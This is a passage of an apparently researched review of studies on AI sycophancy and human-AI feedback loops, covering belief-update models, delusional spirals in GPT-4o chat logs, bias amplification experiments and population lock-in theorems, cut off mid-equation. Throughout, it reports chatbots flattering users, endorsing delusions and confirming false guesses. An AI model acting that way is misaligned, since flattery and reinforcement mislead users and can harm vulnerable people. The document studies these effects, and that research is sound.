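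An unreliable adviser is hard to detect without outside information. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, helpful models persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust the bad adviser. Its errors didn't depend on what the participant believed, and Chandra and colleagues' model also predicts that frequent errors of this kind are especially hard to detect.

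### Growing confidence without progress

Batista and Griffiths start from a similar user but describe sycophancy differently. Their user draws a hypothesis from her current beliefs and tells it to the AI. The AI then generates an example as if that hypothesis were true, and she treats the example as independent evidence. They prove that, averaged over many users, belief in each hypothesis does not change.

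The likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5 show why. Suppose the user is 60% confident in the true answer. She names it 60% of the time, and then the AI's example supports it with probability 3/5. The other 40% of the time she names the false answer, and the example supports the true one with probability 2/5. Overall, the true answer gets support with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Support raises her confidence to 69.2%, and its opposite lowers it to 50%. The average is

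0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%.

Yet each user's confidence becomes more extreme as examples accumulate. In the long run, 60% of such users become certain of the true answer and 40% become certain of the false one, even though their average confidence in the true answer hasn't changed.

Chandra and colleagues' bot with π = 1 gives a different result because it always supports what the user says, rather than three times out of five. It then supports the true answer with probability 0.6, and average confidence in that answer rises from 60% to 61.5% in one round. A user who started 60% confident in the false answer would, on average, become more confident in it. Average confidence stays the same in both models only for undecided users.

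| | Batista and Griffiths | Chandra and colleagues, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief after one round, starting at 60% | 60% | 61.5% |
| Share who end up certain of the less favoured answer | 40% | about 26% |
| Average number of rounds from undecided to 99% certainty | about 59 | about 17 |

In both models, individual beliefs move and confidence grows. The models differ on whether sycophancy also strengthens the side a group already favours. Researchers could test this by giving people the same moderate belief at the start and checking whether the group average shifts.

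Batista and Griffiths also write that a user's beliefs will concentrate on the hypothesis she put forward. That holds if she keeps putting forward the same one, but in their proof she draws a new hypothesis each time. In the two-answer example, an undecided user ends up certain of the answer she named first only 52% of the time, compared with about 74% with Chandra and colleagues' bot.

### The rule-discovery experiment

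To test their account, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. An AI agent based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another three numbers, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules such as "increases by 2".

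The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the agent. One version received only an instruction to validate people enthusiastically, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The other four gave these results:

| Examples from the AI | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
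| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The effects on confidence were large, at about one standard deviation between confirming and contradicting examples (Cohen's d = 1.04) and nearly two between ordinary GPT-5.1 and random examples (d = 1.92). Confidence also rose by 10.5 points among people who received confirming examples and never found the rule.

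Random examples were clearly better for discovery than ordinary GPT-5.1. The researchers had predicted a difference between confirming and contradicting examples, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Contradicting one guess may not help much, since 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increases by a fixed amount". Random examples can rule out many guesses at once.

The random condition is the best match for the theory's unbiased source, and it produced five times as many discoveries as the ordinary chatbot. It also had the highest dropout, with 16.1% of participants giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. The experiment shows that the ordinary chatbot's examples were far less useful than random ones, but because every group worked with an AI, it can't show whether the chatbot made people worse at the puzzle than they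 would have been alone.

### When agreeable advice moves people the other way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much broader experiment, which found that people's beliefs don't always follow the arguments an AI favours. The 1,510 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30 that included investing, sharing money and estimating taxes. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their final decision.

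The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. If the facts were evenly balanced, the truthful sycophant of Chandra and colleagues would produce this share at π of about 0.5, and a naive user would move further in the direction she already leaned. Instead, the conversations brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked for predictions, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

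One explanation is that, unlike real arguments, facts in the model are interchangeable. Someone who leans towards a risky investment has probably already thought of the possible gains. If a chatbot mentions three gains and one overlooked danger, most of its arguments favour investing, but the danger may be the only new information. In the model, each round brings new facts, so the user has no reason to discount a supporting one as something she already knew.

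Sycophancy still had an effect in the expected direction. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the moderating effect nearly disappeared. People who talked to this version also became more certain than those who talked to the ordinary one. Those who talked to the ordinary chatbot became more certain too, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, even as they moved away from their first leaning. Greater confidence therefore does not prove a spiral, and in tasks with a correct answer it came with smaller errors.

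*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found different effects on confidence and opinion in a study of 200 people. Participants discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of the same chatbot, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that put agreement first. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 3.6% with the ordinary version and 9.7% with the agreement-first version, so more agreement did not consistently make a loss of confidence less common.

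None of these conversations were long enough to test for a spiral. Discussions in Naveed and Fain's study averaged 3.4 exchanges, and in the model, four misleading messages in a row move an undecided user only to 84% confidence.

### Outside sources, quitting and a bot that changes

In both models, the user hears only from the AI. Chandra and colleagues' model makes it easy to calculate how much an outside source would help. Suppose a user is nearly certain of the false answer and talks to the sycophantic bot that may invent claims, with π = 0.5. On average, each reply adds 0.4 to her surplus of misleading messages, because 70% of replies support the falsehood and 30% oppose it. Each randomly chosen fact from elsewhere subtracts 0.2 on average. To drift back towards the truth, she would need more than two such facts per reply, or more than five if π = 1. A friend who mentions the subject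 once a week wouldn't be enough if the user gives every fact equal weight, but a friend could help more by getting her to distrust the bot, which would make her an informed user.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, include evidence in a related model that tracks H, the logarithm of the odds on the delusion. If the user has no prior leaning, and with their example settings, H changes at the rate

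aH − (e^H − e^(−H))/2 − s.

The gain a is the product of how strongly the bot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery, and s is the pull of the evidence. The middle term draws the user back towards indecision, and this pull strengthens as her belief becomes more extreme. Without evidence, a gain below 1 leaves her undecided, while a gain of 2 produces two attractors, at about 90% confidence in either answer. At that gain, the delusional attractor disappears if s rises above about 0.9. However, the evidence comes from sources that the bot retrieves. If the bot picks sources to suit the user, s changes with her belief and becomes part of the feedback loop. Ghosh and colleagues chose the settings for illustration and did not fit them to people.

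Quitting limits the damage, since a user who leaves after five rounds can't get past 88%. But if people who enjoy agreement have longer conversations, the users most exposed to the loop will be the ones least inclined to discount the chatbot's agreement. A model in which everyone stays for exactly 100 rounds can't represent this, and would overestimate the risk for people who leave early. The models also leave out withdrawal from friends, which would remove outside sources when users most need them.

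The bot's π is fixed too, although real assistants often become more agreeable as they build up a history with the user. Suppose a user is 70% convinced of a falsehood. At π = 0.2 the border is at 90%, so she will tend to drift back. If π rises to 0.5 while she is still at 70%, the border falls to 60% and her belief starts to grow. Ghosh and colleagues mention an extension by Gallacher and colleagues in which the bot's sycophancy is part of a coupled feedback loop. Such a model needs data on both sides of the conversation, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that two-way influence fits real chat logs better than one-way influence.

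## Measuring mutual influence in conversations and experiments

Suppose a user's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies both become steadily more delusional over a month. The chatbot may be influencing the user, the user may be influencing the chatbot, or both. A manic episode could also be causing the change in the user, with the chatbot echoing someone who would have changed anyway. All of these can produce much the same chat log.

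The order of events can suggest who influences whom. In a test that goes back to the economist Clive Granger, party A counts as influencing party B if A's and B's past behavior together predict B's next move better than B's past behavior alone. A feedback loop should pass this test in both directions. Passing doesn't prove influence, because a hidden cause that affects one party slightly earlier than the other produces the same pattern.

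### Four pathways in real chat logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues applied a version of this test in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom belonged to a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

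There were too many messages to label by hand, so Moore and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a description, such as endorsing a delusion, with the three previous messages as context. For most descriptions, the cutoff for a match was 7. On a test sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

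Mehta and colleagues then modelled the probability that the next message endorses a delusion. Influence can travel along four pathways: from chatbot to user (reinforcement), from user to chatbot (mirroring), from the user's earlier messages to their later ones (entrenchment), and from the chatbot's earlier replies to its later ones (self-consistency). For the user's messages, the equation is

log-odds = α + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂,

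where z₁ is the influence still left over from the chatbot's replies and z₂ that from the user's own messages. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and adding 0.69 to it doubles the odds. The baseline α and the strengths β vary from person to person. The chatbot's replies follow an equation of the same form.

Each leftover influence has its own rate of decay, λ:

z(next) = e^(−λ)·(z + u),

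where u counts the new delusional messages from the source. This is how the model separates the strength of an influence from how fast it fades. For the user's own messages, Mehta and colleagues estimate λ at 0.29, which gives a half-life of 2.4 messages. One delusional message therefore adds 0.75 to z at the user's next message and about a quarter by the fifth. If the user endorses the delusion every time, these remainders pile up to about 3. On a pathway with a half-life of only half a message, they would pile up to a third, so β would have to be nine times as large to have the same sustained effect.

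The estimates below combine strength and persistence. The last column shows for how many messages a high level of influence remained statistically detectable.

| Pathway | Average addition to the log-odds (95% interval) | Messages with an addition above 0.5 | Messages with an addition above 2 | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to itself | 1.09 (0.77–1.40) | 47.1% | 25.8% | 17 |
| User to themselves | 0.39 (0.24–0.63) | 28.3% | 2.8% | 10 |
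| Chatbot to user | 0.38 (0.21–0.48) | 30.3% | 0.8% | 9 |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 (0.11–0.48) | 12.5% | 3.2% | 4 |

The chatbot's influence on itself is clearly the strongest. Adding 1.09 to the log-odds triples the odds, which would raise a 10% chance of a delusional reply to 25%. Adding 0.38, the average from chatbot to user, would raise the same 10% chance only to 14%. The intervals for the three weaker pathways overlap, so their order is uncertain. The user's influence on the chatbot came in short bursts, while the chatbot's influence on the user was rarely as intense but lasted longer.

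A model with all four pathways fitted the logs substantially better than one without the pathway from chatbot to user. This is evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that the loop gain exceeds 1, the level above which a change keeps growing.

A chatbot's influence on itself can strengthen a feedback loop between person and AI, although it is not such a loop itself. If part of the assistant's support carries over in the earlier two-equation example, then m(next) = b·h + r·m. With a = b = 0.5, raising r from 0 to 0.6 doubles the resting conviction from 1.33 to 2.67, even though neither side has become more responsive to the other. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

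### What the logs cannot identify

Topic is a serious alternative explanation for the chatbot's self-influence, because the model has a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. For example, a user might talk to a chatbot equally often about a new theory of physics, where 80% of replies endorse a delusion, and about cooking, where 2% do. If every reply is independent of the one before it within each topic, then across both topics, 78% of the replies that follow a delusional reply are also delusional, compared with 15% of those that follow a sober one. A model that ignores topic would estimate strong self-influence where there is none.

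The labelling could create a similar illusion. The language model was given the three preceding messages because a reply like "Yes, exactly" is unclear without context. But if delusional context makes the model more likely to label an ambiguous message as delusional, its errors will look like influence from one message to the next. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the labels contain no errors.

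Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so their sample cannot show how often the same kind of mutual influence fades without leading to delusions.

The estimates also don't describe how beliefs change over weeks. The model resets all influence to zero at the end of each conversation, but users carry their beliefs into the next one. One participant pasted a message into conversation after conversation to preserve the chatbot's personality. The half-life of 2.4 messages measures how long one message influences what the user writes next, but a delusion can last far longer.

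More data of the same kind may not help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a simple learner who repeatedly chooses between options and sees each one succeed or fail. If an option succeeds 60% of the time but the user mistakes a third of its failures for successes, the user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 73% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these two people apart, however long the record.

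An intervention can sometimes distinguish biased users from unbiased ones. Biechy and colleagues show that if an observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The proof requires a bias that grows with the user's confidence. The test would not work for someone who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because that person reacts to a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. Real chat logs contain much more than choices, so the theorem does not rule out learning from them, but it shows why timing alone may be insufficient.

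Researchers can easily intervene on the chatbot's side because they can rerun the chatbot. They could take a real log, replace one delusional reply with a sober one, and have the same model continue both versions many times. The difference between the continuations would directly measure the chatbot's influence on itself. Editing a user's message instead would measure how much the chatbot mirrors the user. Measuring the chatbot's influence on people requires experiments with people, because researchers can't rerun a user's side of the conversation.

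### From people to an algorithm and back to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of such experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main one, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second per array and judged whether the faces in each were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

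Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. Another 50 people did the task, first alone and then with the network. In each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The experimenters tracked the answers people gave before seeing the network's, so a rising bias could not come from copying the network's answer on that array. In a parallel chain, people replaced the network. They studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, and a third group saw their judgements.

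| Share of "more sad" answers (correct share: 50%) | Chain with the network | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people trained on those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, working with a partner | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The new group's bias grew from block to block with the network, and in the last block they called 61.4% of the arrays sad. Their answers did not change significantly with a human partner.

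The network exaggerated the bias because human judgements of these faces are inconsistent. If the labels were random but "sad" 53% of the time, the best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time. The network did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on such labels, but its bias stayed at 3 points when they trained it on accurate labels with the same proportion of "sad".

People learned more from the network partly because its bias was larger and partly because it was labeled as an AI. When the experimenters presented its answers as another person's, the participants' share of "sad" answers reached 55.3% in the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, the share reached 54.6%. Both figures are above the baseline but well below 61.4%.

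The first group was 3.1 points above the correct share and the new group ended 11.4 points above it, so the loop gain, the factor by which one trip multiplies the bias, was roughly 3.7. If the gain stayed the same, people would call over 90% of the arrays sad after a second trip.

But Glickman and Sharot trained the network only once, on one group's judgements, and tested its influence on a different group. They did not update it while the new group used it or retrain it on that group's answers, so the experiment covers only one turn of the feedback loop. A second turn might amplify the bias much less, because people who have learned from the same network may agree with one another more, and their answers would then contain less of the noise that leads a network to amplify bias. The bias might also fade between turns. In the first group, it fell from 6.7 points to 1.9 after the first block,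 without any intervention. It is not yet known whether the bias that people learned from the network lasts.

In another experiment, influence could run only from the algorithm to people, because the algorithm's answers followed a preset rule. The task, given to 120 people, was to estimate what share of moving dots went to the right. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while working with an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5. The two effects were equally large by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so asking users whether a chatbot has changed them is a poor substitute for measuring the change.

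### Simulated users

Simulation lets researchers study how each side of a conversation influences the other at every turn without putting anyone at risk. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 conversations about not being invited to lunch by coworkers. The simulated users began with different degrees of paranoia, and the chatbots had instructions that ranged from reinforcing it to asking questions. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

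Each side's paranoia predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. The influence is mutual, but it need not escalate. The product of the coefficients is 0.17, so a change passed from one side to the other and back would shrink to about a sixth of its size unless the persistence of each side's own paranoia sustained it.

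The coefficient from user to chatbot is evidence about GPT-4o-mini, but the one from chatbot to user is not good evidence about people, because the "user" is also a language model with the same tendency to adapt to whatever text it receives. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *PRISM-X* (2026) suggests that it matters. With human users, more sycophantic messages tended to precede more sycophantic replies (a coefficient of 0.15), but with simulated users the relationship was slightly negative (−0.08).

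### A trial that would separate the explanations

A randomized trial could distinguish mutual influence from one-way influence and from change that would have happened anyway. People would be randomly assigned to use an assistant that adapts to them, one that has adapted to somebody else, one that never adapts, or no assistant, and the trial would follow them all for months. The first two groups repeat the comparison in the partner swap that would test HACD-H.

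The obvious analysis, comparing the groups' average outcomes, could miss the loop completely. Suppose a person's conviction is what they would reach alone plus the assistant's support, and an adaptive assistant's support is half its user's conviction. The loop gain is then 0.5. Take one person who would reach 1 alone and another who would reach 3:

| Assistant | First person | Second person | Average | Gap |
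|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adapts to this user | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Adapts to another user, chosen at random | 3 on average | 5 on average | 4 | 2 |
| Never adapts, with support fixed at 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

All three assistants raise the average to 4, but only the one that follows its own user widens the gap. The trial should therefore test how strongly people's starting points predict where they end up. Researchers could also try to influence a random half of each group, for example with an article arguing for one side, and see whether the effect fades more slowly when the assistant adapts to its user. Detecting such differences usually takes many more participants than detecting differences between averages.

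The group with someone else's assistant is the hardest to set up. An assistant that asked a participant about another user's holiday would reveal the swap and breach that user's privacy. Researchers could transfer only the assistant's manner, such as how readily it agrees, and keep its facts about the current user accurate. But an agreeable assistant would still echo the current user, so this would break only the slow loop through memory or retraining. To break the fast loop within a conversation, researchers would also have to fix which side the assistant supports, such as the one the other user favoured. Chandra and colleagues made a similar comparison in simulation when they replaced their sycophantic bot with one that errs regardless of the user's opinion.

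Existing trials include parts of this design. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,400 US adults used a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or none. Of those with an AI, 84.3% completed all 12 sessions over three weeks. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomised personalisation itself for five days and found that several changes came mainly from repeated exposure. Neither trial included an assistant that had adapted to a different user.

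The trial would have to use everyday opinions, because deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical. Someone other than the assistant should ask participants about those opinions outside the chat, since people may write things to a chatbot that they don't believe.

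## One AI learning from a whole population that learns from it

When one model learns from all its users and then answers all of them, it creates a feedback loop that a trial randomising individual users would miss. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop can lead to what they call lock-in, where a population settles on a false belief that new evidence no longer dislodges. Bob's case involved a different kind of lock-in, that of one person's preferences.

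### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, one AI and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements that nobody else sees. The AI pools the users' current beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each user then combines the broadcast with her own measurements, giving more weight to whichever seems to rest on more evidence. She mistakenly treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although her own belief went into it. The AI also treats the users' beliefs as independent evidence when it pools them, although its last broadcast has already shaped them.

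Suppose two users, Ann and Ben, fully trust the AI, and it fully trusts them. Ann measures 10 and Ben measures 20. The AI pools these into an estimate of 15, worth two measurements. Ann combines this with her own measurement and gets (10 + 2 × 15)/3 = 13.3, which she counts as worth three measurements. Ben gets 16.7, also worth three. In the second round, the AI again arrives at 15 but now counts it as worth six. Before the third round, each user takes a new measurement and gets 12.

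| | Ann's belief | Ben's belief | Measurements each belief seems to be worth | Measurements actually taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 3 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 7 | 2 |
| After round 3 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16 | 4 |

The average of the four measurements is 13.5, but Ann and Ben end up with estimates around 14.8. The two new readings have too little influence because the users have counted the first two several times.

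Trust determines how fast this happens. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means treating a belief based on ten measurements as if it were based on one. If w is the apparent weight of a user's belief, then after each trip round the loop

w(next) = number of own measurements + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ · w.

The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is the loop gain. For Ann and Ben it is 2, so w goes from 1 to 3 and then to 7.

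### When the truth wins

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and almost surely do not if it is greater than 1. Above 1, the weight of the pooled belief grows exponentially, while a user's own measurements accumulate one at a time and soon stop mattering.

With N = 101, there are 100 users. If both trust values are 0.1, the gain is exactly 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and beliefs still approach the truth, although the users eventually become overconfident. Raising both values to 0.11 gives a gain of 1.21, and the population locks in. An extension of the theorem lets trust vary between users and over time, as long as it changes slowly and the gain stays above 1 by some fixed margin.

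The theorem shows that the final belief is wrong, but not by how much. If each user takes one new measurement per trip round the loop and the gain is g, the first round's measurements have a share of 1 − 1/g in the final belief, and each later round's share is smaller than the previous one by a factor of g. (The published proof gives the early rounds even more weight, because of a slip in expanding the recursion, but the theorem holds either way.) The final belief is as accurate as a plain average over (g + 1)/(g − 1) rounds. With 100 users and a gain of 1.1, that is 21 rounds, or 2,100 measurements, and the typical error is about 2% of the error of a single measurement. A user working alone would need 2,100 measurements to do as well.

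The population in this model can therefore lock in on a very good estimate. The danger is greater when the truth changes, or when the early evidence misled everyone in the same way. At a gain of 1.1, all the evidence that arrives after round 50 accounts for less than 1% of the final belief. If the true number rose by 10 at that point, the population's estimate would never rise by even 0.1.

### Does trust shrink as the group grows?

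The condition looks easy to meet when N is large. If 100 million users each trust the AI at 0.1, the AI needs to trust each of them at only one ten-millionth. But Qiu and colleagues caution in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

Whether lock-in occurs depends on how quickly the trust value λ₁ shrinks as the number of users grows. If the AI reports the average confidence of its users instead of adding their evidence together, then λ₁ = 1/(N − 1) and the gain equals λ₂, however many users there are. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than their own measurements. If λ₁ shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of users, the gain still grows without limit. Averaging seems closer to how chatbots behave, since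 an assistant doesn't sound more certain in proportion to how many people use it. Nobody has measured either trust value for a real assistant, so we don't know whether today's systems are above the threshold.

The model also leaves out forces that work against lock-in. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people. An AI that runs its own experiments or checks a proof by computer brings in evidence that its users' beliefs have not shaped.

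### How often the AI updates, and from whom

A related model gives the speed of retraining a larger role. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), each person gets one private signal at the start and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. The AI's output, a, moves towards m, a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs:

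a(next) = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m,

where a high ρ means slow updating. People don't keep track of how certain they are, so confidence cannot explode as it does in the lock-in model. Everyone eventually agrees, and the measure of success is how close the consensus comes to the simple average of all the original signals.

Even without an AI, segregation distorts that consensus. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to a member of their own group as to an outsider. By the model's formulas, the majority's signals get 78% of the weight instead of the 67% that its share of the population justifies. If both groups rely equally on an AI that gives the majority more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes the consensus worse.

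A developer could try to correct this by giving the minority more weight, but the right correction depends on how segregated people are and how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that help across a range of these conditions. Such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but there are essentially none if it updates too fast, because its output then closely follows beliefs it has just helped to shape.

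Slower retraining would also help in the lock-in model, though less completely. It would leave the gain unchanged, so a population above the threshold would still lock in. But if each feedback cycle took ten times as long, users could take ten times as many measurements per cycle, and the final belief would rest on ten times as much evidence.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that specialised AIs, each trained on the people who have first-hand knowledge of a topic, always improve learning. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. This result depends partly on the assumption that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, which the global AI averages in as if it were information. A real language model trained on everything can often tell an expert's account from a guess.

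The lock-in model omits another route to shared error because its users never see one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or verify it. When they can see others using answers without checking, they check less themselves, and the population tips into overreliance. Making verification visible reverses this. If real people behave the same way, a company could reduce the risk without retraining the AI, for example by showing how many users had checked an answer.

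### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues tested whether lock-in also occurs when beliefs are sentences by simulating 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, saw opinions from the group and gave its own. The simulated people were told that the authority had expertise and how much they trusted it, and then revised their opinions.

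Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 across eight runs. In one run, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was close to 0.9.

The instructions may explain much of this. The simulated people were told to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which pushes opinions away from the middle. The authority was told to pick one of the group's existing beliefs, and in the published transcripts it saw only five at a time. Copying from small samples reduces diversity by chance alone. If each of 100 people copied a randomly chosen member of the group in every round, all but one of the original opinions would disappear in about 200 rounds on average, even without an authority or trust. A control in which the authority cannot see the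 group's opinions would help separate the effect of the loop from these causes.

The simulation also could not test the theorem's central claim. The topics were matters of opinion and the simulated people gathered no evidence, so there was no correct answer they could miss. Whether lock-in appears can depend on such details of the design. In an earlier design, simulated users edited a shared list of statements, and the list collapsed into a single topic. Qiu and colleagues traced the collapse to a rule that cut the list off after 100 items. When they removed the rule, lock-in disappeared, and they discarded the design.

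Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in this kind of study. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their opinions before and after they read three Reddit comments, then had six language models simulate each person. People often kept their original opinion, while the models changed theirs more often but by smaller amounts. Even a small difference could accumulate over 200 rounds. The models also tended towards neutral positions, which makes it more likely that the extreme endings in the lock-in simulation came from its instructions.

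### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to share the data. The version they used covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. If the loop is narrowing people's ideas, the concepts in users' messages should become less diverse, and the decline should speed up when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

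A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and a clustering program arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, take two random concepts from the messages and find the smallest branch that contains both. Then

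diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of tree / size of branch]) / log(size of tree).

Diversity is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if, for every pair, the smallest branch containing both is the whole tree. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if that smallest branch always has 1,000 concepts.

This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 99% of pairs in that tree are completely unrelated and 1% are identical. The average ratio is then about 10,000, and diversity falls from 1 to 0.33. A few users who keep returning to one subject could therefore change the result substantially, even if everyone else's ideas were as varied as before. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated use. This helps, but a person can also repeat a subject without using a template.

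On the main measure, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users and fall with use among heavy ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users keep discovering things to do with a chatbot, and that light users who find it unhelpful drop out.

The results at version changes were more consistent. For all three changes with enough data, the trend in the main measure bent significantly downward when the website switched versions. Two of these downward bends were fairly robust to the choice of measure. The third, when GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 arrived, was not significant on four of the six measures, and on one of those four the estimated change was upward.

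A second analysis followed individual users from the top 1% by activity and adjusted for the date, their language and other differences. Each version change went with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The effects were modest, with diversity on the two significant measures falling at each version change by about a tenth of the standard deviation that remained after the adjustments.

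A change in who uses the website is a strong alternative explanation for the population trends. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the dataset, lists self-selection bias among its limitations, although Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of it. Most users probably work in computing, links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss topics they would avoid elsewhere.

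Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, show that population trends can be misleading about how individuals change. They followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, and messages became much more complex, but individual users hardly changed. The population trends were about three times as large as the changes within individuals and came mostly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

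Hicke and Tomlinson also examined WildChat and found that text generation rose from 23% to 55% of conversations between March 2023 and August 2024. That shift could change the mix of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. They conclude that WildChat does not represent typical chatbot use. This weakens the lock-in analysis's assumption that WildChat's users are roughly similar to the wider population whose data might shape new versions of GPT.

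Qiu and colleagues reply that most outside causes change gradually and so would not produce a sudden bend. But a new version can bring in different users, or lead the same users to try different tasks, on the day it arrives. Following individual users deals with the problem of different users, but the evidence from that approach is weaker.

Even a clear effect within individuals would not establish a loop. A new version may answer in a different style, refuse different requests or be better at certain tasks, and any of these could narrow what people write about, even if the new version had learned nothing from them. A developer could test for the loop by training two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent conversations, then assigning users to them at random. Qiu and colleagues call their own evidence early-stage and say that AI companies are best placed to run randomised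 studies.

### Human ability, data quality and model capability

Lock-in concerns what people believe. A population could also lose the ability to produce good knowledge in the first place, which would leave future models with worse training data. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe this with three state variables: human cognitive ability H, data quality Q and model capability M. The rates at which they change are

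rate of H = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

rate of Q = cH − dA + r_Q

rate of M = eQ − fS + r_M.

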